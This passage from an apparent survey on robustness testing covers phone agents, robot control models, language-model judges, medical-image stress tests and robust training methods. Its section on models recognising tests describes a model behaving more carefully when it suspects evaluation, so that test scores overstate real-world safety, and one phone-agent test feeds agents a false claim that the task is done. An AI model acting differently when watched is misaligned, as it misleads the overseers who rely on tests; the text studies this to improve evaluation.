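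### Changing what a phone agent sees and is told

*OS-SPEAR* (Wu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 agents that operate phones and computers by looking at the screen. Part of the toolkit measures robustness on 1,000 Android screenshots, each with an instruction and a known correct next action. Some tests alter the screenshot and others alter the accompanying text. The table gives the agents' average success rate, calculated from the published results, and the largest fall for any one agent.

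| Change | Average success | Largest fall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7% | – |
| Other parts of the screen blacked out | 52.0% | 13.8 |
| Screen cropped around the target | 54.6% | 11.1 |
| Heaviest of three levels of noise | 55.6% | 8.0 |
| False statement that the task is complete | 54.5% | 27.9 |
| Agent's own past actions in shuffled order | 61.8% | 3.9 |
| Steps for this task in scrambled order | 63.8% | 4.8 |
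| Irrelevant personal details | 57.9% | 8.8 |
| Steps for a different task | 47.7% | 27.5 |

Blacking out and cropping left the correct target visible but lowered scores more than noise over the whole picture did. The agents evidently use the rest of the screen to work out where they are. Steps for a different task lowered scores the most on average, and they affected every agent.

The averages don't show how much the agents differed. When the text falsely stated that the task was complete, Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 62.8% to 34.9%, while UI-Venus-1.5-8B's rose slightly, from 68.4% to 69.2%. Whether Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong depends on who supplied the statement, because stopping might be sensible if it came from the user.

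Scrambled steps improved the scores of 21 of the 22 agents. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents can find what they need without relying on the order of the text. A simpler explanation is that a list of the right steps contains much of the answer, even in the wrong order. To find out whether order matters, a tester would have to compare the scrambled list with the same list in the correct order.

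These hints also distort the robustness ranking, which uses each agent's average relative loss over all the changes. Qwen3-VL-2B came second of 22, partly because its success rate rose from 42.0% to 56.2% with the scrambled steps. It averaged 41% success over the ten altered conditions, while UI-Venus-1.5-8B averaged 66% but came tenth. A buyer who looked only at the ranking could choose the agent that fails more often, as with the relative corruption error for image classifiers.

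Accuracy on single steps is also a poor guide to how many tasks an agent will finish. In the toolkit's separate performance test, where tasks averaged 9.5 steps, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B got 63% of steps right and finished 11.3% of tasks. Qwen3-VL-4B got only 53% of steps right but finished 11.9%. If errors were independent across steps, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B would finish only about 1% of its tasks (0.63 to the power of 9.5). Errors therefore cluster in certain tasks, and some, such as ending the task too soon, do more damage than others. An operator can't calculate the drop in finished tasks from the drop in accuracy on single screenshots, and so needs tests in which the agent works through the whole task and its mistakes affect later steps.

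### Shifts before and during a robot's task

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests robots on whole tasks in simulation. It extends LIBERO, a popular set of tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Control models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements now succeed at most of the original tasks. But some of the best models reached for the can after the testers had removed it, or moved towards its usual place after the testers had put it elsewhere.

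The benchmark separates two kinds of change. A *static shift* is in place before the robot starts and stays the same throughout, for example a camera mounted at a different angle. A *mid-task shift* occurs while the robot is working, as when someone moves the basket after the robot has picked up the can. The 22 static and 20 mid-task shifts cover the layout, the surroundings, the camera images, the timing of commands, the robot itself and the wording of the instruction. The developers applied them to 40 tasks and reviewed the results in six rounds, discarding versions that a robot could not complete, which left 1,648 altered tasks.

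In a test of 17 control models on eight of the original tasks, success rates without any shift ranged from 63.8% to 98.5%. Static shifts lowered them by 25 to 42 percentage points (32 on average), and mid-task shifts lowered them by 17 to 33 points (26.5 on average). FastWAM succeeded more often than π0.5 without shifts (97.8% against 93.3%) but less often with mid-task shifts (70.1% against 73.8%).

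The two averages depend on which shifts are in each list, so they do not prove that mid-task shifts are easier. Comparing the same kind of shift at the start and mid-task is more informative. The model LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of runs when an object's destination was changed from the start, but in 29.2% when it changed mid-task. With a changed camera position, it succeeded in 6.3% of runs when the change was there from the start and 60.8% when it came mid-task. One likely reason is that a robot whose camera moves late has already completed part of the task with a familiar view. Lasting changes in timing, such as a constant delay, left 15 of the 17 models with a success rate of 5% or less. π0.5 succeeded in 0.8% of runs under that shift, but in 87.5% when the delay was temporary.

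Rewording the instruction did little harm, but the developers also found that some models made nearly the same movements when the instruction was meaningless. A model that ignores its instruction will pass any test of rewording. The tester should therefore also change the instruction so that a different action is correct, and check that the robot's behaviour changes.

To find out why mid-task shifts cause failures, the developers froze the camera picture for a short time, starting just before the shift. Without a shift, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 45.6% of the time with the frozen picture and 97.1% with live pictures. When the target object moved, the rates were 0% and 5.4%, so the model made little use of the new information. When there were obstacles in the robot's path, four of the five models examined did better with a frozen picture, and Cosmos Policy's success rate rose from 9% to 50%. For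 these models, seeing the obstacle may have reduced success more than the physical obstruction did.

Success rates appeared to fall sharply when shifts were combined. π0.5 succeeded in 70.0% of runs with a tighter opening and 92.5% with a recoloured object. If the two shifts caused failures independently, it would succeed in about 65% of runs with both, but it succeeded in only 12.5%. The other four models tested scored between 9% and 13%. Such similar scores are suspicious, because a model would also score 12.5% if it always completed one task in eight and never the other seven. The combined versions of those seven tasks may have been impossible. The review does not seem to have covered combinations, because the number of tasks reviewed (1,648) equals 40 tasks times 42 single shifts, minus 32 invalid versions.

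Pausing the robot after a mid-task shift raised average success by 19 to 28 points for four of the five models, but this result has a similar warning sign. The paused π0.5 scored exactly 93.1% under each of ten different shifts, almost the same as its 93.3% with no shift. The pause may have kept those shifts from affecting the robot, in which case the scores don't measure its ability to recover.

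*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also cautions that the control models may have encountered the eight evaluation tasks during their original training. Its results may therefore measure how well the models handle changed conditions in familiar tasks. Unfamiliar tasks could be harder under such conditions.

### Why each condition needs repeated runs

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing each of 100 tasks, and a change in conditions has no effect on it. The tester runs each task once in the original conditions and once in the changed ones. On average, the agent will complete 16 of the tasks the first time and fail them the second (0.8 × 0.2 = 16%). If the tester lists these as tasks that the change "broke", every example will be due to chance.

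Another 16 tasks will go from failure to success, so the overall success rates will be similar. But some testers keep only the tasks that the agent completed in the original conditions, because a task that already failed can't get worse. The success rate then appears to fall from 100% to 80%, although nothing has changed.

Testers should run each task several times in both conditions. At the 95% confidence level, the difference between the two success rates has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points with one run per task in each condition, and about 3.5 points with ten. The original condition should be repeated as often as the changed one, because those runs show how much the results vary when conditions stay the same.

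Paul and colleagues' search is especially prone to this error because it runs the model once on each paraphrase and stops at the first difference, so one chance difference ends it. If a model wrote a different program 7% of the time regardless of the wording, the search would stop after 1/0.07 ≈ 14 paraphrases on average, which is about what happened. Wording may still have had an effect, but the experiment can't separate sensitivity to wording from ordinary variation, and complex tasks could plausibly increase both. Running the original description 14 more times would show how often the program changes when the wording stays the same.

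The robot experiments did include repeated runs. Most of the detailed success rates are multiples of 1/60, which suggests 30 runs of each of the two tasks in a group. That makes 240 runs of the eight tasks under each shift, and a margin of error of about 6 points for a success rate of 70%, so a drop of 26 points is much larger than chance would explain. But the margin applies only to these eight tasks. More runs would make it smaller but would not show how the robots handle other tasks, so a tester with a fixed budget usually learns more by adding tasks once each existing task has had a few runs.

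### Grading errors that look like fragility

Because written answers vary so much, testers often have a second language model, called a *judge*, grade them. The judge's verdicts can be unstable too. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for measuring this instability. The tool has the judge grade the same answers several times, then makes edits that should not affect the grade, and compares how often the verdict changes with and without the edits.

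In one audit, DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded 250 conversations on a scale of 1 to 10. When nothing changed, 4.0% of its grades differed between runs. When the audit tool reordered the grading criteria without changing their content, 15.9% differed by more than the permitted one point, and one answer's average grade fell from 9.5 to 2.0. Without the repeated runs, a tester would have attributed all of the 15.9% to the new order.

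Repeated grading can miss weaknesses in a model used as a judge. When the small model Gemma 3 4B chose the better of two answers, it changed its choice in less than half a percent of repeats but in 14 to 16% of cases after harmless edits. A stable judge can also be consistently wrong. On the graded conversations, Gemma was the most stable of the three judges tested but the least accurate.

These errors matter most when they are more common in one condition than the other. Suppose an agent answers 80% of requests correctly, whether the requests are formal or chatty, and the judge accepts 5% of wrong answers in both cases. It rejects 5% of correct answers to formal requests, but 15% of correct answers to chatty ones, because their looser style doesn't fit its criteria. The measured success rates are

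formal: 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 5% = 77%,

chatty: 0.80 × 85% + 0.20 × 5% = 69%.

The agent seems to lose 8 points, but the judge's errors account for the entire drop. If the judge made the same errors in both conditions, they would not create a false loss, but they would make a real loss look slightly smaller.

Graders that run code or compare actions can also mark acceptable behavior as wrong. A description of a text-editing program may not specify what should happen when the text is missing, so one program might return nothing and another might report an error. Both satisfy the description, but a test that expects one of these results will fail the other program. Similarly, a grader that compares actions may fail a phone agent for opening the settings by searching for them when the recorded answer was to scroll.

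Judges that miss faults can also hide a loss of robustness. On school mathematics problems, Hassell and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with the reference verdict 98% of the time, but detected only 49 to 68% of the answers that another model had deliberately corrupted, depending on which model corrupted them. Gemma detected about 10%. Before a tester reports whether robustness fell, a person should check a sample of passes and failures from both conditions without knowing which condition each came from.

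### When a model recognises the test

A language model that has read a great deal about AI testing may infer from the wording of a request, or from an oddly empty email account, that it is being tested. If it then behaves more carefully than it would in use, the test measures the wrong behaviour. This problem differs from having seen the test questions in training, because a model could recognise a new test by its style.

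For example, suppose an agent asks for confirmation before deleting files in 98% of the cases that it takes for tests, and in 90% of all others. If it recognises 60% of tests, its score is

0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 90% = 94.8%.

In real use, the model assumes that the situation is genuine and asks before deleting files in 90% of cases. Its rate of deleting files without asking is therefore about twice what the test suggests. A later version that recognised 90% of tests as tests would score 97.2%, even if its behaviour in real use had not improved.

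Perturbations can make it easier for a model to recognize a test. For example, phones do not normally show black rectangles over half their buttons, and people seldom ask a programmer to replace a protagonist. When a model behaves differently on such inputs, the cause may be the changed conditions or the input's resemblance to a test. None of the three studies of code, phones and robots separated these causes.

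A tester can measure how well a model recognises tests by mixing test sessions with records of real use and asking the model how likely each one is to be a test. The AUC of its answers shows how well it can tell the two apart. A low AUC does not rule out recognition, because the model may respond to cues that it does not report. The tester should therefore also run matched pairs that differ only in a suspected cue, such as a placeholder name, and check whether behaviour changes. As in any other comparison, each pair needs repeated runs.

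Testers can reduce the problem by using realistic test material. They can build cases from real requests, leaving in the original typing errors and irrelevant messages, and choose changes that operators have seen. They can also run the system silently on live cases, as the London breast-screening team did. Silent running is harder with an agent, because its next input depends on what it has just done. Blocking every action limits the trial to one step at a time. To test longer sequences, the tester can let the agent continue in a copy of the real system, but the copy has to be convincing at every step.

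## How well artificial tests predict performance in the field

Evaluators test a detector in artificial fog to estimate how well it will work in real fog. Researchers check whether such tests predict field performance by running the same models on artificial data and on real data from the new setting, then comparing the changes in performance. Few studies do this, because it requires labelled data from the new setting, and evaluators use artificial tests mainly when they don't have any.

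### Direction, rank and size

Suppose three models lose 4, 8 and 12 percentage points of accuracy at a new site, and two stress tests had given these forecasts:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Right direction | Pearson's r | Kendall's τ | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real loss | 4 | 8 | 12 | – | – | – | – |
| Test 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.0 points |
| Test 2 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 100% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 2.3 points |

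*Direction* is the share of cases in which the forecast and the real change have the same sign. *Pearson's r* measures how closely the pairs of forecast and real changes follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. *Kendall's τ* (tau) compares rankings. It is the number of pairs of models in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Test 2 ranks A and B in the wrong order and the other two pairs in the right order, so τ is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The *mean absolute error* is the average distance between the forecast and the real change.

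Test 1 is better for choosing among the three models because it ranks them in the correct order. But the losses it predicts are only a quarter of the real ones, so an operator who can accept a loss of 5 points would wrongly approve B and C. Using Test 2, the same operator would correctly reject B and C but would also wrongly reject A.

A forecast of field performance also has to be more accurate than a trivial one. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024), a change of medical scanner lowered performance in 11 of 14 settings, so always predicting a drop would have given the right direction 79% of the time.

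### Generated X-rays from another scanner

The most direct recent comparison is *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, by Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues at Imperial College London (2026). It compares simple image changes with *counterfactual* images, which show what a patient's X-ray might have looked like on a different scanner.

The generator is based on a causal diagram in which scanner type and recorded sex influence the image. It compresses an X-ray into a set of hidden numbers, taking the scanner into account. The user then changes the scanner label, and the generator rebuilds the image from the same numbers, which should change the picture's appearance but preserve the patient's anatomy. The generator learned from images labelled with scanner and sex but not diagnosis.

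Stammel and colleagues trained three classifier designs, three times each, on images from a single group, such as one scanner or one sex. The tasks were to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection of more than 160,000, and to sort mammograms from EMBED, which has more than 290,000, into four breast density categories. They then measured how performance changed on real images from another group, on counterfactual images of that group, and on images with altered gamma (the brightness of the mid-tones), contrast, brightness, sharpness or blur.

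To keep label shift out of the comparison, the researchers selected real chest X-rays to match the original test set's shares of pneumonia cases and age groups. For mammograms, they matched breast density. The study therefore measures the effect of changed images but not of the different mix of diagnoses that a real new site would often have as well.

| Change | Results compared | Right direction, counterfactuals | r, counterfactuals | r, best simple change | τ, counterfactuals | τ, best simple change |
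|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray: scanner | 18 | 100% | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Chest X-ray: sex | 18 | 83% | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 0.70 | at most 0.36 |
| Chest X-ray: scanner and sex | 36 | 100% | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Mammogram: scanner | 27 | 96% | 0.69 | lower | 0.53 | – |

The chest X-ray scanners are a good test of whether counterfactuals predict the direction of a change in performance, because performance fell on Philips machines and rose on those from IDC, the other manufacturer. The counterfactuals reproduced both changes. In mammography, performance fell on all three new scanners, so always predicting a decline would have done about as well as the 96%.

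The counterfactuals also came closest to the size of the change in performance in nine of 11 target groups. For pneumonia, the team measured average precision, which averages the share of alarms that are correct over the possible alarm thresholds and is 1 for a perfect model. On the Philips scanner, the mean absolute error was 0.017 for counterfactuals and 0.041 for the best simple change to the images. On IDC, the errors were 0.032 and 0.031, respectively.

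For mammograms, the counterfactuals underestimated the loss in AUC, most of all on the 2000D scanner, where they were off by 0.031. The simple changes suggested almost no loss on that scanner and were off by 0.033 to 0.040. The real loss there was therefore probably about 0.04, and the counterfactuals predicted perhaps a quarter of it.

### What the correlations contain

Stammel and colleagues pooled results from different classifiers and shifts. They give no significance tests because, they warn, these results are not independent. The nine classifiers facing the same shift were tested on the same images, which in one group included only 54 pneumonia cases. If those cases happened to be unusually easy, all nine results would rise, and training more classifiers would not correct the error.

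Pooling the two scanners' results also inflates the correlations. Of the 18 results, nine come from Philips and nine from IDC, and they form two separate clusters. A test that correctly predicted the average change on each scanner would therefore get a high r even if it could not predict any differences between classifiers.

The eighteen results form 153 pairs, 81 of which match a result from one scanner with a result from the other. If every classifier did worse on Philips and better on IDC, the counterfactuals ordered all 81 correctly, because they predicted the direction of every change correctly. Ordering the other 72 pairs at random would then give a Kendall's τ of about 81/153 = 0.53, and the reported value is 0.49. The scanner experiment therefore offers no evidence that counterfactuals can pick the more robust of two classifiers facing the same new scanner, which is what a hospital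 choosing between products needs.

The other chest X-ray experiments are more encouraging. With 36 results in four groups of nine, τ would be 486/630 = 0.77 if the ordering were perfect between groups and random within them. The reported τ is 0.83, so τ within groups must have been at least 0.25 on average, meaning at least 63% of those pairs were in the right order. The same calculation for the change of sex gives at least 0.36, or 68% of pairs.

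The comparison with simple changes also favours the generator. The classifiers had trained on blurred and colour-altered images, which gave them some protection against the simple tests. Each simple change had one fixed strength, and none was aimed at a particular scanner. Brightening mammograms therefore produces the same forecast of performance for all three new scanners, whereas the generator produces different images for each.

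The generator can simulate the target scanners because its training images included some from those scanners, though not from the patients in the test. The study therefore does not show that it can simulate equipment missing from its training data, and Stammel and colleagues limit their claim to shifts represented in that data. A hospital could use the method if it had plenty of images from a new scanner but few diagnoses. This is realistic for a rare disease, since the matched Philips test needed 6,179 labelled images to include 121 cases of pneumonia.

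### Unintended changes in generated images

A generator may change more than the tester asked for. Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, asked an image generator for "a photo of a plate in the grass" and found that an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of the plates. The main problem was that almost all the generated plates were empty, whereas plates in ImageNet usually have food on them.

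Vendrow and colleagues then had the generator learn a separate code word for each ImageNet category from that category's training images. Using the code word for "plate" produced plates that resembled those in ImageNet, and putting them on grass lowered accuracy only from 90% to 75%. On generated images of empty plates without grass, accuracy was 6%. The team also photographed real plates to confirm that the lack of food was the cause. A tester who relied only on the first result would have spent money on pictures of plates on grass rather than pictures of empty plates.

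A generator can also produce a different mix of cases from the real one. *Towards Virtual Clinical Trials of Radiology AI with Conditional Generative Modeling* (2025) compared errors on real and generated scans, using models that did significantly worse on a new population. Giving the generated patients the same recorded attributes as the real ones was not enough, because patients with the same attributes can differ in body composition. After the researchers discarded generated scans outside the range that defined each population, the average error on real scans fell within the 95% confidence interval of the error on generated ones. This correction required knowing how the real populations had been selected.

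Generated images can help predict performance on real images without being perfect copies. For *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), researchers used generative models to recreate 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears. A classifier could largely tell the copies from the originals, yet error on the copies gave at least a rough indication of error on the originals. *Synthetic Data in Radiological Imaging* (2024), a review, recommends stricter checks on generated data used for testing than on data used for training, because an unrepresentative test set makes the performance estimate wrong. In the review's best example of success, a simulated trial comparing two mammography techniques reproduced the result of a real trial with hundreds of women.

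### The ImageNet studies

Earlier doubts about artificial tests came mostly from studies using ImageNet. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 models under 213 conditions. Some conditions were artificial, including the corruptions of ImageNet-C. Others used unaltered photographs, such as those in ImageNetV2, a new test set whose makers followed the original collection procedure as closely as they could.

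Models with higher accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test also tend to have higher accuracy on the new photographs. To separate robustness from this general advantage, Taori and colleagues define the *effective robustness* of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β gives the shifted accuracy typical of standard models with that ordinary accuracy. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. If standard models with those ordinary scores typically reach 70% and 80% on the shifted test, the first model has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second −4, even though the second is still slightly more accurate after the shift.

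Among nonstandard models, most of which used a robustness technique, effective robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. No single artificial change predicted robustness to all the natural shifts, though brightness and Gaussian blur did better than most.

Later studies report much higher correlations, but they compare models' scores under each condition rather than how far those scores fall from clean images. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, person, car and so on. The models' scores on artificially corrupted scenes had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Scores can correlate closely even when the losses are unrelated.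 If one model scores 90% on clean images and another 70%, and every condition lowers each score by a few points at random, the first model will still score higher under every condition.

*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) correlates the losses of 21 ImageNet models on synthetic corruptions with their losses on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. It groups 40 corruptions so that training on one member of a group tends to protect against the others. Sets of six corruptions drawn from two groups had an average correlation of 0.70. The correlation was 0.76 with one corruption from each of six groups and 0.80 with three from each, so variety evidently helps. But the models range from a small network to very large ones trained on far more images, so ordinary accuracy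 may explain part of the correlation.

The correlation between results on artificial tests and in the field was 0.76 for scores on street scenes and 0.70 to 0.80 for losses on ObjectNet, but only 0.24 for effective robustness, which removes the effect of ordinary accuracy. The studies used different images and models, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the apparent success of artificial tests comes from ordinary accuracy, which the held-out test already measures.

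Results for single conditions are more useful to an operator. Agnihotri and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between performance in artificial and real snow, but only 0.35 for fog. Artificial frost (0.68) predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Brightened images predicted performance at night poorly (0.27). The fog result is a reason for the depot to be cautious about tests with artificial fog, although the artificial fog in that study did not get thicker with distance. Fog calculated from visibility in metres might predict performance better, but someone would have to compare it with real fog.

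### Predicting from ordinary accuracy

A model's accuracy on ordinary data might itself predict its accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary data. They rescaled both axes with Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. On many datasets the points then lay close to a straight line. The share of variance that the line explained (R²) was 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for satellite images from later years.

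Such a line can be used to predict a model's accuracy at a new site. Suppose two models score 80% and 90% on the ordinary test, and 65% and 78% at the new site. On the stretched scale, the ordinary scores become 0.84 and 1.28 and the new-site scores become 0.39 and 0.77, so the slope is 0.88. A third model with an ordinary accuracy of 95%, or 1.64, should reach 0.77 + 0.88 × (1.64 − 1.28) = 1.09 at the new site, which is 86%. This works only if someone has already tested other models on labelled data from that site.

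The linear relationship also fails in some important cases. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals, models that were right about 95% of the time on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a new one. How well the line fits also depends on the type of artificial change. For small photographs, R² was 0.99 with artificial fog but 0.44 with Gaussian noise.

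Higher ordinary accuracy can also go with lower accuracy after a shift. This happens when a pattern helps on the training distribution but misleads elsewhere, as the surgeons' ink marks might in a clinic that does not draw them. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this inverse relation on Camelyon17 and on four of five further datasets. They argue that earlier researchers missed it by comparing too narrow a range of models. On Camelyon17, it appeared when they followed a model through successive rounds of training, and disappeared when they kept only each model's final version. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that errors in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can also make the relation negative.

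Accuracy on ordinary and shifted data can be positively correlated overall but negatively correlated on some of the shifted data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. The correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86. They then searched the fifth collection's 71,433 images and found a subset of 55,000 (77%) on which the correlation was −0.60. For example, models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain disorders of the lining of the lungs.

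The search looked for such images and needed their correct answers, so a hospital could not run it in advance. The correlation was near zero on the images that were misclassified most often, so the search was not just picking out hard cases. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". This is possible, but a negative correlation across 1,800 models does not establish that the best model on average is the worst on those data.

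*ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods that forecast accuracy from unlabelled data and found that they fail when subpopulations differ in a misleading pattern that is strong in the training data. Without such a pattern, their average rank correlation with the true results was between 0.64 and 0.79. For language models, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compared results on pairs of shifted test sets after removing the effect of performance on unshifted data. Some pairs agreed and others were negatively correlated, and the same pair could agree for one model and disagree for another, so a language model's result on one shifted test set is poor evidence of its result on another.

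### Ranking, finding weak conditions and forecasting

The evidence best supports using artificial tests to find conditions worth checking. The generated images of plates led Vendrow and colleagues to a real weakness, although their first explanation of it was wrong, and the counterfactual X-rays showed which scanner would reduce performance. A test used this way does not need to estimate the size of an effect accurately, because a small sample of real data can confirm or rule out a large one. Fifty photographs of plates on grass would give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, easily small enough to distinguish 75% accuracy from 2%. A test result that shows no problem is weaker evidence, since the simple tests on mammograms missed most of the loss in performance.

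The evidence for ranking models is mixed. If two models differ widely in ordinary accuracy, the better one usually remains better, though Camelyon17 is an exception, and the held-out test already identifies it. If their ordinary accuracy is similar, a stress test could help choose between them, but a buyer should give it weight only when it closely imitates the expected change. In the Imperial study, even tests aimed at the right scanner and sex are guaranteed to order only about two in three pairs of models correctly within a group.

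Forecasting a specific performance figure is not yet justified without labelled data from the new setting. The counterfactuals came within 0.01 of the real change in average precision for some groups but missed by 0.03 for others, and the artificial results could not be used to tell which forecasts were bad. The sepsis estimate was close at a second hospital, but that is a single case. An operator who needs to know whether accuracy will be 90% or 86% has to measure it on site, which takes nearly 1,200 labelled cases for a margin of error of 2 percentage points.

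## Training for robustness to the same changes

When a test shows that a model fails in fog, or at hospitals whose doctors order few tests, the developer can try to remove the weakness by training the model differently. The options are to alter the training inputs, to change the quantity that training minimises, or to change the data. Each is a departure from ordinary training, also known as *empirical risk minimisation*, which looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss on the n training cases:

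minimum over θ of (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)].

This average weights each condition by its share of the training data. If fog makes up 1% of the images, an error rate of 40% in fog adds 0.4 percentage points to the overall error, so training puts little pressure on the model to reduce it.

### Training on altered inputs

*Data augmentation* applies random alterations to the training inputs and keeps their labels. If T is a randomly drawn alteration, the objective becomes

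minimum over θ of the average of ℓ(f(T(x); θ), y) over training cases and draws of T.

Training uses each image many times, and the program applies a new random alteration each time. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) use a typical set of alterations for photographs: they crop at a random size and shape, mirror at random, vary the colours, and turn one image in ten grey. They note that augmentation can be especially important when the alterations approximate the differences between settings.

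As in testing, the altered images need no new labels as long as the correct answer stays the same. A photograph of a bird can keep its label when mirrored, but a road sign with an arrow can't, because mirroring reverses its meaning. The main drawback is the extra computing time.

The developer also has to choose how often each severity occurs. The depot's requirement covers visibility from 50 to 1,000 m. If the program draws visibility evenly from that range, only 5% of the foggy training images will have visibility below 100 m, where people are hardest to detect. Drawing the logarithm of visibility evenly raises that share to 23%.

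The gain can be large for the alteration used in training. For example, Shen and colleagues' retrained ResNet50 closed about half of its gap to human performance on blurred images. That result provides little evidence about robustness to other alterations.

### Varying the simulator

Many robots learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its *policy*, the rule that selects its actions. Most of this practice takes place in a simulator, because a real robot is slow and breaks. *Domain randomisation* changes the simulator's settings from one attempt to the next. The settings can affect appearance, such as lighting, colours and camera position, or physics, such as mass, friction and motor strength. If J(π; ξ) is the total reward that policy π earns under settings ξ, the objective is

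maximum over π of the average of J(π; ξ) over randomly drawn settings ξ.

Other methods aim for the highest reward under the worst settings in a given set. Some train an opponent that pushes the robot or distorts its sensor readings and earns a reward when the robot fails.

In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 14 robust methods with six ordinary ones under 220 altered conditions, on tasks that included simulated walking robots, robot arms, mazes and vehicles. They trained each method five times and scaled the scores so that random actions would score about 0 and a good reference policy about 100. The robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the ordinary ones under the mildest changes and 5.1 points higher under the most severe, and both groups got worse as the changes grew.

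Part of this lead comes from the strong ordinary algorithms that many of the robust methods build on, so the table also gives each method's gain over its base algorithm. "Online" methods train in a simulator, and "offline" methods train on recorded data.

| Type of method | Lead over all ordinary methods | Gain over own base algorithm | 95% interval for the gain | Methods with a matching base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
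| Online, disturbs the simulator | 9.6 | 6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 | 2 |
| Online, changes the learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 | 3 |
| Offline, generates possible futures | 9.8 | 2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 | 3 |
| Offline, changes the learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 | 1 |
| Offline, alters the recorded data | 7.6 | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 | 1 |

The offline methods that generate possible futures have the largest lead, but three quarters of it comes from their base algorithm. The 6.6-point figure for disturbing the simulator appears to be an average of domain randomisation and a method that trains an opponent, so it does not measure domain randomisation alone. Among the online methods that change the learning rule, two used about five million training steps while their base algorithm used two million, so the extra training may explain some of the 5.5 points. Domain randomisation and its base algorithm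 each used one million steps. Most of the effort in domain randomisation goes into building a simulator with adjustable settings and choosing their ranges.

A method's purpose did not fully predict which changes it handled well. On a one-legged hopping robot, domain randomisation varied only gravity, the robot's body and the strength of its motors during training, yet it also did best when commands arrived late. When Chen and colleagues applied several changes at once, the best online and offline methods both fell below half of their normal scores.

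A system can also achieve a high success rate while causing damage. In a drawer-opening task under conditions outside the training ranges, domain randomisation matched the 99.6% success rate of a method called SPiDR. But SPiDR kept the strain on the robot's joints within its limit in 84% of attempts, and domain randomisation never did. SPiDR's objective includes a penalty for strain, and developers who care about a side effect need to include it in the objective in the same way.

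### Training against the worst distribution

The second approach keeps the inputs and changes the objective. *Distributionally robust optimisation* looks for the model with the lowest worst-case loss. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, write it as

minimum over θ of the maximum, over distributions Q in a set B, of the average loss under Q.

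In the group version, B contains every possible mix of some named groups. The worst mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so the objective becomes

minimum over θ of the maximum over groups g of R_g(θ),

where R_g is the average loss in group g.

A common procedure gives each group a weight and alternates between two steps. It first multiplies each weight by exp(η × the group's loss), where η sets how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.02 and 0.30, the new weights with η = 1 are 0.43 and 0.57. The worse group's weight keeps growing until the model improves on that group or the losses become equal.

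Suppose the depot's developer has to choose among three models, and 90% of the training images show day and 10% show night:

| | Error by day | Error by night | Error in dense fog | Average error, day and night | Worst of day and night | Worst of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 30% | 60% | 4.8% | 30% | 60% |
| Model B | 5% | 12% | 50% | 5.7% | 12% | 50% |
| Model C | 20% | 22% | 25% | 20.2% | 22% | 25% |

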